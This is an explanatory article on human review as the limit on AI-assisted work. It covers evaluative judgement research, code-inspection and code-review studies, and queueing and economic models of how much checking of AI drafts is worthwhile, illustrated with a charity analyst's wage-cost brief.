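# Human Judgement as the Limit on AI-Assisted Work: Review, Testing and the Choice of Reviewers

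## What evaluative judgement is and what review did before AI

Evaluative judgement is the ability to decide how good a piece of work is and what standard it should meet. Teachers use it to mark essays, editors to pass articles for print, and programmers to approve changes to each other's code. It has become a practical concern because AI systems now write reports and software in minutes, and somebody still has to decide whether the result is fit to use.

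Suppose an analyst at a charity that runs care homes asks an AI system for a two-page brief on what next year's rise in the minimum wage will cost. The brief arrives four minutes later, with headings, a table and a confidently worded summary. The director wants it by the end of the day. The analyst can send it, correct it, or discard it and start again, and choosing well may take far longer than the writing did. The brief is a draft until someone accepts it for use. Review means reading a draft, or trying it out, in order to accept, correct or reject it.

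### Where the idea comes from

The term "evaluative judgement" comes from research on higher education. *Developing evaluative judgement* (Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the "capability to make decisions about the quality of work of oneself and others" and argues that universities should teach it as a goal in its own right. Several of the same researchers have since applied the term to AI in *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence* (Bearman, Tai and colleagues, 2024).

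Much of the underlying analysis is older. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, tried to explain why students often fail to improve even when they receive accurate feedback. Sadler argued that learners need to understand the standard, be able to compare their work with it, and know ways to close the gap. Grading requires only the first two, so a reviewer may be able to reject a draft without being able to repair it.

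Sadler also explained why this kind of judgement is hard to reduce to a checklist. Some criteria are sharp, such as whether an answer is correct, and in principle one can always tell if they are met. Others are fuzzy, such as the originality of an essay, which is a matter of degree. Only a few of the many possible criteria matter for any one piece of work, and a competent judge has to choose them, sometimes setting aside a rule that normally holds. There is often no independent way to confirm the judgement when it is made. Sadler did not count a second judge as independent confirmation, because two people reading the same essay are using the same method.

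A reviewer needs to check that a piece of work is the kind requested before judging its quality. In *Beyond feedback*, Sadler (2009) observes that students asked for a critique often hand in a synopsis with some conjecture added, and seem unaware of the mismatch. Their work can't be judged as a critique because it isn't one. The charity's director could face the same problem, since even a clear summary of wage law is no use to someone who needs a recommendation.

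Skill at judging one kind of work also doesn't carry over freely to another. Boud, Dawson and colleagues (2018), in *Creating an agenda for developing students' evaluative judgement*, reject the idea of a generic process that people learn once and apply everywhere, because standards are part of the practices of particular disciplines and professions. They add that someone may judge work very well without being able to produce it. An analyst who judges care-home budgets well may therefore be little help in reviewing database code, and may not write the best budgets either.

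### Three different checks

"Is this brief right?" covers at least three tasks, which call for different things from the person doing them.

One kind of review is checking against a known answer. For example, if a brief gives an hourly wage rate that the government has published, the reviewer checks that the two match. This takes care and access to the source but little judgement, and a simple program could do it.

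Another is checking against a stated specification, which usually mixes sharp criteria with fuzzy ones. The analyst asked for two pages, figures for all eleven homes and a source for every number. Checking that all eleven homes are included is mechanical. But if the request also said that trustees with no financial training should be able to follow the argument, somebody has to judge whether they could.

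The analyst still has to decide whether the specification was right. Perhaps the director is deciding whether to reopen contracts with local councils, and that depends on the cost of agency staff on night shifts, which the analyst never asked about. The brief could match every published figure, satisfy every line of the request and still be useless. To notice this, the analyst has to know what the director is trying to do, because comparing the draft with the request won't reveal it.

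People neglected this task long before AI. Michael Fagan, an engineer, moved from hardware to software at IBM in 1971. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that projects there counted a requirements document as complete once the responsible people had signed it. They often signed because the deadline had arrived, and rarely with a clear understanding of the contents. Development then went ahead on that basis, so programmers could follow the document faithfully and still build the wrong thing.

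### Tests, pull requests and the counting of errors

A software test is a repeatable check, usually automatic, that compares what a program does with what it should do. A programmer might write one that gives a payroll program forty hours at a known rate and fails if the total is wrong. Tests suit problems with known answers, and they cover only the parts of a specification that someone has turned into such comparisons. If the payroll program should handle night shifts differently but nobody thought to say so, the tests won't catch the mistake.

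Most human review of software now happens in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The author submits the changed files with a short description of what the change does and why. Reviewers see the added and deleted lines, comment on them, and either ask for corrections or approve the change. A change must be approved before it merges into the version everyone else builds on.

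An escaped defect is an error that passes review and reaches the person who uses the work, such as a wrong figure that the director quotes to a council.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer separates good from bad. The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Say the brief contains 100 statements, of which 10 are wrong, and the analyst flags 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Even with these rates, more than half of the flags (9 of 17) are on sound statements, and the analyst misses two errors. The hit rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, since one who flagged every statement would score 100%.

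Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that should lead one to reject it. An analyst who sees a different rate in the official wage table but keeps the AI's number is showing automation bias. An analyst who never had the table may have been careless or too trusting, but didn't disregard any evidence.

### Inspections at IBM

Software has an unusually long record of attempts to measure review, starting with *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976). The paper describes a formal meeting of about four people: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Everyone studies the material alone first. In the meeting, a reader, usually the programmer, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the others look for errors.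 The moderator notes and classifies each error, and the group moves on without designing a fix. Errors are fixed afterwards, and the moderator confirms each fix. Sessions stop at two hours because most teams find fewer errors after that.

This was slow work. Fagan's planning rate for the meeting was 150 lines of code an hour, and the whole procedure took four people about 90 to 100 person-hours per thousand lines of systems code. Fagan justified the expense on the grounds that correcting an error early was 10 to 100 times cheaper than correcting it in the last half of the development process.

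Fagan measured inspections by "error detection efficiency", a hit rate equal to the errors an inspection finds divided by all the errors present beforehand. If the hit rate is 50% and an inspection finds ten errors, about ten remain. In an insurance company's program of 4,439 statements, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and the programmers' own testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so the hit rate was 82%. In a systems programming case, it was about two thirds.

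These are good results, with some reasons for caution. Fagan had devised the method and chosen the cases, and he warned that they could not represent every situation. The total includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so the true hit rates were the same or lower. Fagan also reported no false-alarm rate.

The inspections also had a deliberately narrow aim. Fagan defined an error as anything that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from producing its expected or specified results, and he ruled out discussing alternative designs during the meeting. So a code inspection checked the code against a specification without evaluating the specification itself. In the 2002 history, Fagan reported that adding even one more objective to an inspection made it significantly worse at finding defects, but he gave no figures.

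### What reviewers at Microsoft wrote about

Modern code review has several objectives. It no longer involves a meeting, assigned roles or reading aloud, and reviewers comment through a software tool when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied the practice at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorting 570 review comments by subject.

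Programmers most often named finding defects as their top reason for reviewing (44%), but only 14% of the 570 review comments were about defects. Another 29% suggested improvements, such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts. Most of the defect comments dealt with small logic errors, and only six raised a high-level defect. One senior developer described reviewers who commented on formatting but missed security problems.

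Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to the difficulty of understanding code changes. Interviewees said the hardest part of a review was working out the reason for the change. Surveyed programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, and 91% of them said unfamiliar files took longer to review. To understand a change, reviewers read the description, ran the code, sent emails and, 20% to 40% of the time, talked to the author in person.

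*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a second account from Microsoft, reports a similar pattern. About 15% of review comments indicated a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. Familiarity with the code mattered here too. Code authors found 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Comments were less useful in reviews with 20 or more changed files.

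The title of that paper claims more than its figures support. The software blog Entropic Thoughts pointed out in *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* that the share of comments about defects differs from the share of defects that reviewers find. Reviewers could catch every bug and still produce the same 15% if they also wrote many comments about naming. The blog adds that with four comments per review, more than half of reviews would contain one about a defect. The figure is about 48% if such comments fall at random, but the objection holds. Neither Microsoft paper counts the defects that reviewers missed, so neither can show what share they found. The papers do establish that, at one company, most of what reviewers wrote was not about defects, and that finding deeper faults depended on knowing the code and the reason for the change.

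### The other purposes of review

Review was also valuable because developers learned from it. All but one of the developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned learning unprompted. Code authors picked up conventions and techniques from reviewers, and reviewers learned how parts of the system worked. Only 8% of programmers ranked learning as their main reason for reviewing, and only 12 comments explicitly addressed it, but comments are a poor measure of what people learn by reading.

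Review also spread ownership of the code. One manager used it to train "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. Others valued it because nobody could change the product secretly. Review also made changes accountable, since a named colleague had looked at each one and agreed to it, and people knew whom to ask when it failed. The position paper *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI systems can now serve the usual goals of review more cheaply than people can, but it still reserves human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

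### What changes when AI writes the draft

The old practice of code review developed around authors who worked at human speed. Even then it took a lot of time. Czerwonka and colleagues put reviewing at six hours a week per developer and the median wait for all approvals at about 24 hours. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little supervision, can now produce whole pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that practitioners commonly complain that agents write code faster than people can review it.

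AI drafts also look finished. Clumsy wording or untidy code in a person's draft hints at where the thinking was hurried, but an AI system can present a wrong figure as neatly as a right one. Monperrus argues that agents can write hundreds of plausible, consistent lines of code containing subtle errors, which reviewers then approve because the code looks correct and the tests pass. Monperrus offers no new experiment to support this, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

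The loss of an author may be the more awkward change, since reviewers at Microsoft often went to the author with questions. The person who instructed the agent knows what they wanted, but may not know why it chose a particular approach. That person is often also the only reviewer. In public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. The comparison reverses if that developer is counted as an independent reviewer.

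The analyst at the charity is in the same position, both requesting the brief and checking it. If the staffing numbers look odd, the analyst can ask the AI system why it used them, but the fluent reply will be another draft to check.

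## Why review can limit output: ceilings, queues and costs

An analyst who receives a brief in four minutes still has to check it, and the checking time limits how much faster the whole job can go. When several people send drafts to the same reviewer, waiting for review can take longer than the review itself.

### A ceiling on any one task

Suppose the care-home brief would take the analyst three hours to write unaided. With AI, the analyst spends 10 minutes writing the request, waits 4 minutes for the draft, and spends 46 minutes checking it against the wage tables and the charity's staffing records. That makes an hour, so the job goes at most three times as fast.

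Lijo (2026) states the general rule in *Counting the Bandages*. If a task takes H minutes unaided, and a worker with AI spends P minutes specifying it, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking, the speedup can't exceed H/(P + L + V). Repairs reduce the speedup further. If four drafts in ten needed 30 minutes of correction, the average brief would take 72 minutes and the speedup would be 2.5.

Lijo presents this as a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole job. A faster AI system therefore helps the analyst only a little. Cutting the wait from 4 minutes to zero raises the ceiling from 3 to 3.2, while halving the checking time raises it to 4.9.

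Running several agents at once removes the waiting, since the analyst can check one brief while the AI writes another. But each brief still needs 56 minutes of the analyst's attention, so even with a hundred agents the analyst finishes about one an hour. The ceiling is lowest where checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. If the only way to check the brief were to rebuild the whole estimate by hand, AI would save almost no time.

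The easiest way to go faster is to check less. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst looks far more productive but has left the errors for someone else to find later. A speedup figure therefore means little without a count of the errors that got through. The ceiling also takes V as given, so it doesn't show how much checking is worth doing.

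### Why queues form before reviewers run out of time

If a reviewer can clear an average of 4 items a day and an average of 3 arrive, the average turnaround, including both the wait and the review, is one day. If 3.8 arrive, it is five days. At 4 or more, the backlog keeps growing and turnaround never stabilises. These figures assume a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, in which the average turnaround in days is 1 divided by the spare daily capacity, so 1/(4 − 3) = 1 and 1/(4 − 3.8) = 5.

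A queue forms even when the reviewer can clear drafts faster than they arrive on average, because they arrive unevenly. On a quiet morning the reviewer runs out of work, and can't save the idle time for an afternoon when five drafts turn up together. With little spare capacity, the backlog from one such afternoon takes days to clear. At 3 arrivals a day, an average of 3 items are waiting or under review, and at 3.8 the average is 19. With the reviewer working at the same speed, this 27% rise in arrivals makes turnaround five times as long.

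Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to work done with AI. It gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

- **Congestion, ρ/(1 − ρ).** Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the team's available time that incoming work takes up. The factor is 1 at 50% utilisation, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%, which is why the turnaround above rose so steeply.
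- **Unpredictability, (1 + c²)/2.** The squared coefficient of variation, c², is the variance of task times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every task takes equally long, and 1 for the random review times above. One job that drags on all afternoon delays everything behind it, so two teams with the same average task time can have quite different waits.
- **Average task time, m/C.** A task needs m hours of human attention on average, and the team supplies C hours of attention per hour.

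For the reviewer with 3 arrivals a day, the formula gives 3 × 1 × ¼, or three quarters of a day of waiting. The review itself takes another quarter of a day.

Bartolucci and Vivo interpret C as the capacity of the few people who can review, which may be much smaller than the team's total hours. They also assume arrivals are random but don't cluster. Drafts that all come in just before a board meeting would make waits longer.

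### When a faster average means a longer wait

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a team can do a task by hand or review an AI draft of it. Some errors escape review and come back to the same team as extra work. In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). Each AI draft takes half an hour to review, and 15% of drafts later need repairs averaging about 2.3 hours. The mean time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25 because most tasks are now short and a few take much longer.

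If the team can supply one hour of attention per hour, AI lengthens the wait when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive each hour and shortens it when more do. The formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI at 0.5 arrivals an hour, but almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI at 0.9. The occasional long repair holds up the queue, and a team with time to spare gains too little from saving nine minutes a task to make up for that delay, while a team close to its limit benefits a great deal from even a small cut in its average load.

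Bartolucci and Vivo prove that, in this model, using AI for either all tasks or none gives the shortest wait if the tasks are all alike and the queue is stable either way. They expect partial use to make sense once AI suits some tasks better than others.

The paper's title, which continues "When Faster Tasks Slow Down the Workflow", suggests a bigger effect than this example produces. The formula covers only the wait before work starts. Below the crossover, AI adds at most about 10 minutes to that wait, while taking 9 minutes off the average task. From arrival to completion, a task takes about a minute longer at worst. Serious delay would require longer or more frequent repairs than Bartolucci and Vivo assume. Nobody measured these inputs in a workplace. Bartolucci and Vivo say that variability under AI is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on rare failures that may surface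 long after the work is handed over.

### When AI can relieve an overloaded team

A team that receives more work than it can do by hand has a simpler problem, since its queue will grow until the average load falls. AI can lower the load only if

r + p(r)μ < τ

where r is the time spent reviewing a draft, p(r) is the chance that an error escapes a review of that length and causes rework, μ is the average time the rework takes, and τ is the time the task takes by hand. In the example, the left side is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33, or 0.85 hours, against 1 hour by hand. If repairs averaged 3.5 hours instead, the left side would be just over 1.02 and AI would add to the overload. The speed of drafting doesn't appear in the condition at all.

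More careful review doesn't always reduce the total load either, because it raises r as it lowers p(r). In the example, adding 15 minutes to every review would reduce the load only if it cut the share of escaped errors from 15% to about 4% or less.

Meeting the condition may still not be enough to stop the queue from growing. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, the team has to use AI for more than about 61% of them. At 1.2 an hour, the queue grows even if the team uses AI for every task, because each hour brings 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 hours of work.

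The result also depends on who corrects the errors, and Bartolucci and Vivo warn that corrections made outside the team can go uncounted. If a council finds the wrong wage figure and the finance office spends a week sorting it out, the analyst's team will have no record of that time, and AI will seem to take less staff time than it does. Bartolucci and Vivo also treat the team as a single pool, which suits colleagues who both write and review. Faster drafting saves no time for a senior reviewer who never wrote the drafts, so the relevant comparison for that reviewer is between checking an AI draft and checking a colleague's. They suggest modelling junior and senior staff separately, since AI could relieve one group while overloading the other.

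The most doubtful assumption is that arrivals stay fixed when a team adopts AI. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that AI could make requests easier to submit and bring in more marginal ones. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, cite an experiment by Ju and Aral in which AI assistance raised output per worker by 50%. If the drafts reaching the four-a-day reviewer rose by the same proportion, 3 a day would become 4.5 and the backlog would grow without limit. Restoring the one-day turnaround would require a capacity of 5.5 a day. In practice, authors may hold drafts back, or reviewers may check less, which Bartolucci and Vivo show can be a rational response to a long queue.

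### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues ask which work people will hand to AI and how much of it they will pay to check. They assign two costs to every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and is higher for more complex tasks. The cost to verify is the reviewer's wage, multiplied by the time until the true outcome is known and divided by the reviewer's experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors within milliseconds, but a bad venture investment may take years to show.

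AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. The organisation can afford to check the result when verification costs less than its budget for the task. That budget depends on how much an error would cost the organisation. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The zone names below come from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are invented.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example at the charity |
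|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Calculating pay from timesheets |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year plan for which homes to keep |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Fitting a grab rail in a bathroom |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Rebuilding a demoralised team |

Most of the paper's warnings concern the runaway risk zone. An organisation can save money there by using AI output that nobody has properly checked, especially if someone else pays for the errors. Stricter liability would make the organisation willing to spend more on checking, which would move some tasks into the safe zone.

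Catalini and colleagues also define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify, and argue that it will widen. The gap is an imperfect measure of the danger. If 60 tasks in 100 are cheap to automate and 60 are affordable to verify, but only 40 are both, the gap is zero, yet AI can cheaply do 20 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say that the risk comes from such unchecked tasks rather than from the gap itself.

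### Does human checking have to stay slow?

The prediction of a widening gap assumes that computing power lowers the cost of automating work but not the cost of having people verify it. In the paper's core equations, computing power affects only the cost of automation, so it is unsurprising that AI outpaces human review. Catalini and colleagues do allow for tools that reveal errors sooner and for training that builds experience, but they predict that these will improve more slowly than AI. They give no measurements of how verification costs have changed.

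Their evidence for rapid progress is mostly about production. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray reports their figure that the accuracy of AI coding tools on SWE-bench rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. SWE-bench grades solutions to real software problems by running tests, so the figure comes from an area where much of the checking was already automatic.

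Catalini and colleagues agree that some checks are cheap. For example, people can confirm a mathematical proof without knowing how an AI system found it. But they count a check as execution rather than verification once it becomes fully measurable, as a software test is. Human verification stays expensive partly because this definition excludes the cheap checks. The definition is a reasonable way to isolate the work left for people, but it can't show how much of that work there will be.

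Catalini and colleagues' use of feedback time is also questionable. A plan may take ten years to succeed or fail, but no charity pays a reviewer to watch it for that long. They justify the calculation by saying that whoever approves the plan remains liable throughout. That is a cost of bearing risk, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't reduce it. The length of a queue depends on the hours reviewers spend reading, which could be few even for a ten-year plan.

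An experienced reviewer can cost more per check than a less experienced one. A reviewer who works twice as fast but is paid two and a half times as much costs 25% more. Catalini and colleagues expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer, partly because AI takes over the junior work people learn from.

AI might do the checking instead. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) considers what would happen if machine evaluation became so cheap that organisations used it everywhere. A firm that now samples a tenth of its transactions could check all of them. Hill distinguishes three tasks: evaluating work against a criterion, judging which grounds matter, and authorising an organisation to act. The cost of one may fall without the cost of the others falling too.

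Cheap evaluation could create more work for people. Suppose a firm checks 100 of its 1,000 invoices by hand. If an AI reviewer screens all 1,000 and refers 12% to a person, people now have 120 invoices to check. Hill hypothesises that the amount of evaluation would grow, but says this may not happen if demand is low or if preparing evidence and handling exceptions costs too much.

Catalini and colleagues raise a different objection, that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI system that wrote the draft. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives this some support. Its nine AI judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. Adding AI reviewers therefore helps less than their number suggests. The result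 doesn't show that people would do better, since human judges can share a method too, as Sadler pointed out.

The assumption that human checking is slow is most plausible where nobody can define a correct answer precisely. *The Verification Shift* (2026), an opinion note from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation that presents no data, argues that AI can sometimes verify AI in formal domains, but that strategy, policy and software design still need people who understand the work well enough to challenge it. Those people tend to be a firm's most experienced employees, whose time is already scarce.

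### Judgement as a complement to AI

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give a more optimistic account of how AI changes the value of human judgement. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), they treated AI as a technology for prediction and defined judgement as working out the payoffs of a decision. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they split judgement into two skills. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that a piece of work could be started or improved. Payoff judgement is the ability to know which action suits a situation, or to recognise that a draft serves its purpose.

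Opportunity judgement, the ability to spot possible improvements, always makes the tool more valuable in the model. In the simplest version, a worker keeps improving a piece of work until they can't think of another improvement. If the chance of spotting an improvement in each round is γ, and each improvement is worth M after the cost of making it, the expected total is γM/(1 − γ). Suppose AI raises M from 10 to 15. A worker who spots an improvement half the time gains 5, while one who spots an improvement 80% of the time gains 20, because that worker uses the tool in many more rounds.

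Payoff judgement is less certain to gain value. People put in less effort when they have a tool, and if their effort falls far enough, the work may become less likely to succeed, which makes the ability to recognise and use a success worth less. The same economists had already argued in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgement and lowers the returns to others. Deciding whether to accept a draft is closer to payoff judgement, so their strongest result doesn't directly cover most review. That result fits the analyst who notices that the brief should have included agency staff on night shifts.

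Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better tools may discourage full automation. An automated system relies on judgement fixed in advance, whereas a person can adapt to unusual cases, and a better tool makes that flexibility more valuable. This result assumes that the machine's disadvantage stays constant as the tool improves. Catalini and colleagues reply that the disadvantage will shrink as AI systems learn from recorded expert decisions. They see time as the lasting limit, since someone who can judge one agent's output can't give a hundred agents the same attention.

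Neither paper measures how fast the machine's disadvantage is shrinking. Catalini and colleagues have the better argument about time. In the bicycles model, payoff judgement is a probability and takes no time, so a backlog of unread drafts can't form. The two accounts are still compatible, because AI can make good judgement more valuable while also producing more drafts than people with good judgement can read.

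Workers could also spend the time that AI saves on review. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one poor step spoils the whole. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

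Bartolucci and Vivo hold reviewing capacity fixed, which leaves out this kind of adjustment. Suppose the charity moves one analyst from writing briefs to reviewing them, and the two reviewers split the 4.5 drafts a day evenly. Average turnaround would settle at a little over half a day, whereas a single reviewer's backlog would keep growing. The half-day figure holds only if the analyst judges other people's briefs as quickly and as well as the first reviewer, which experience of writing briefs doesn't guarantee.

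## How much checking is worth doing

The analyst with the care-home brief could check it for 2 minutes or for 40. A longer check catches more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the one before. Lijo works out when to stop, using a theory that the US Navy developed in the 1940s for deciding how long to search for a target.

### When another minute stops paying

The model counts every cost in minutes of somebody's time. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer finds it after κ minutes of checking on average, and repairing it takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes later. The chance that V minutes of checking will find an error that is there is

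1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, five minutes of checking finds the error 63% of the time and ten minutes finds it 86% of the time.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute later on. Catching an error saves c − R minutes, because the reviewer still has to repair it. The chance of catching one in the next minute is about q × e^(−V/κ)/κ, which shrinks as the check goes on. Checking should stop when the expected saving from the next minute has fallen to one minute, which gives a best checking time of

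V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the error rate is at or below the threshold q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, so the reviewer should accept the draft unchecked.

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but takes up 600 minutes if it is missed, perhaps because a council has already relied on the figure. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A brief with a 10% chance of an error is worth checking for about 12 minutes. Checking, repairs and missed errors then take 18 minutes per brief on average, compared with 60 if the brief is sent unread. A half-hour check would raise the total to 31 minutes, because the reviewer would find almost nothing in the last 18.

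### Why better drafts needn't mean fewer escaped errors

The table applies the formula to drafts of different quality, keeping the other numbers the same.

| Chance of an error in the draft | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Briefs sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

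The AI is fifteen times more accurate in the third row than in the first, yet just as many errors reach the director. This is because the reviewer stops checking once the share of briefs going out with an error falls to q†, and better drafts need less checking to reach that level. A more accurate AI system therefore speeds up the work without reducing the errors that get through, until it is good enough to use unchecked.

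Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking, provided the rate stays above the threshold q†. If the stakes put q† below 0.1%, improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% saves as much checking as improving it from 90% to 99%, though the gain looks much smaller on a leaderboard.

Fewer errors would escape if they were easier to find. Suppose the AI system put a link to the source beside every figure, and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes. The share of briefs sent with an error would fall to 0.42%, and the best checking time for a draft with a 10% chance of containing an error would fall to about 8 minutes. Lijo hasn't tested this prediction.

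Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who has a fixed number of hours and uses any time saved on review to take on more projects. As the AI improves, each minute of checking displaces more finished work, so the worker checks less. If setting up a project takes as long as the average error correction, their equation for the best review time implies that the failure rate rises from 32% when the AI contributes nothing to 50% by the point where review is no longer worthwhile. The worker still completes 57% more successful projects in the same hours. The model counts only the lost payoff from a failed project, so it suits speculative sales pitches better than payroll.

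### The cost of over-trust

These results assume a calibrated reviewer, one whose belief about the error rate matches the true rate. Over-trust means believing that a system errs less often than it does. If the reviewer believes the error rate is q/m when it is really q, and still does some checking, m times as many errors escape. Lijo shows that the net cost per draft, in minutes, is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

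The κ ln m part is the checking time saved, and the κ(m − 1) part is the cost of the extra escapes.

If the analyst believes that 1% of briefs contain an error when 10% do, m is 10. The analyst checks each brief for less than a minute instead of 12 and sends out 8.5% of them with an error. The timesheet shows a saving of about 12 minutes a brief, but the total loss, including the errors, is 33.5 minutes higher. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only 7 minutes a brief, so a reviewer who is unsure of the rate should guess high.

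In Qi and Wang's model, over-trust can leave a worker worse off than having no AI. With the same set-up time as before, a worker who believes that half the AI's drafts are right, when only 21% are, stops reviewing and completes 35% fewer successful projects than without AI. Qi and Wang prove that if the overestimate is large enough, there is a range in which a more capable model lowers total output. Underestimating the AI only slows the gains.

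A reviewer with accurate beliefs may check just as little if somebody else has to deal with the errors. Lijo assumes that the reviewer counts all the damage from an escape. If the finance office deals with most of it and the analyst counts only 60 of the 600 minutes, the threshold as the analyst sees it rises from 0.85% to 10%, and the 10% draft goes out unread. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict between a worker's interests and an institution's. They prove that workers who are poor at catching errors can produce worse results with AI than without it, even when they know exactly how reliable it is. In their main example, a more capable AI system increases the number of such workers because it makes delegating worthwhile for more people.

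*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping them checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. A reviewer who catches every error raises accuracy by ten percentage points when 10% of drafts are wrong, but by only one point when 1% are wrong. The bonus per correct draft would then have to be ten times as large to reward the same effort equally.

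### How many clean audits justify stopping

A reviewer should stop checking once the error rate is below q†, but estimating that rate requires auditing some drafts. If a team audits k drafts and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Getting this bound below 0.85% takes 352 audits with no errors. The number of audits needed is roughly 3 divided by q†, so if an escaped error lost the team 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the team would need about 3,600.

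An AI system can be good enough to use unchecked and still fail this test. The chance of 352 clean drafts in a row is 17% if its true error rate is 0.5%, and 70% if the rate is 0.1%. The audits also have to be thorough, since the 12-minute check in the example misses 8% of errors. Their results apply only to the kind of task audited, so 352 clean wage briefs wouldn't justify skipping review of a contract.

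### Why a busy reviewer checks less

So far we have counted only the time spent checking a draft, but checking also delays any other drafts that are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo include this delay in their queueing model by assigning reviewer time a value, θ, which rises with congestion. The reviewer in their model glances at each draft, estimates its chance of containing an error, and then decides whether to check it and for how long.

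Bartolucci and Vivo use κ for the speed at which checking removes risk, which is 1 divided by Lijo's κ. In Lijo's notation, and taking the loss from an escaped error as c − R, their reviewer checks only drafts whose estimated error rate is above θq†, for

κ ln(q/(θq†)) minutes

When θ = 1, this is Lijo's rule. If congestion raises θ to 4, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 3.4%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error then gets about 5 minutes of checking instead of 12, and 3.4% of such drafts go out with an error. Once θ passes 11.8, the reviewer accepts all such drafts unread. This is reasonable in the model, because a longer check would do more harm through delays than it would prevent by catching errors.

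Riskier drafts can have the same effect as more drafts. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, the arrival rate stays the same but high-risk drafts become more common. The extra checking and rework congest the queue, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer would check a draft with a 25% chance of an error in the first situation but accept it unchecked in the second. The numbers are illustrative, and Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a heavier load doesn't automatically raise θ. Shorter checks free some time, but the errors they miss lead to more rework.

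Congestion also changes how a better AI system affects quality. The share of checked drafts that go out wrong is now θq†, so if better drafts shorten the queue and lower θ, that share falls. The benefit disappears if the team fills the spare time with more drafts, as the worker in Qi and Wang's model does.

### What changes when the assumptions do

The logarithmic formula assumes that a reviewer who hasn't yet found an existing error is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier one. When Lijo let that chance rise or fall during the check, the formula failed and the escape rate no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. But Lijo proves that over-trust never makes a reviewer slower and never reduces escapes, however the chance of finding an error grows with time.

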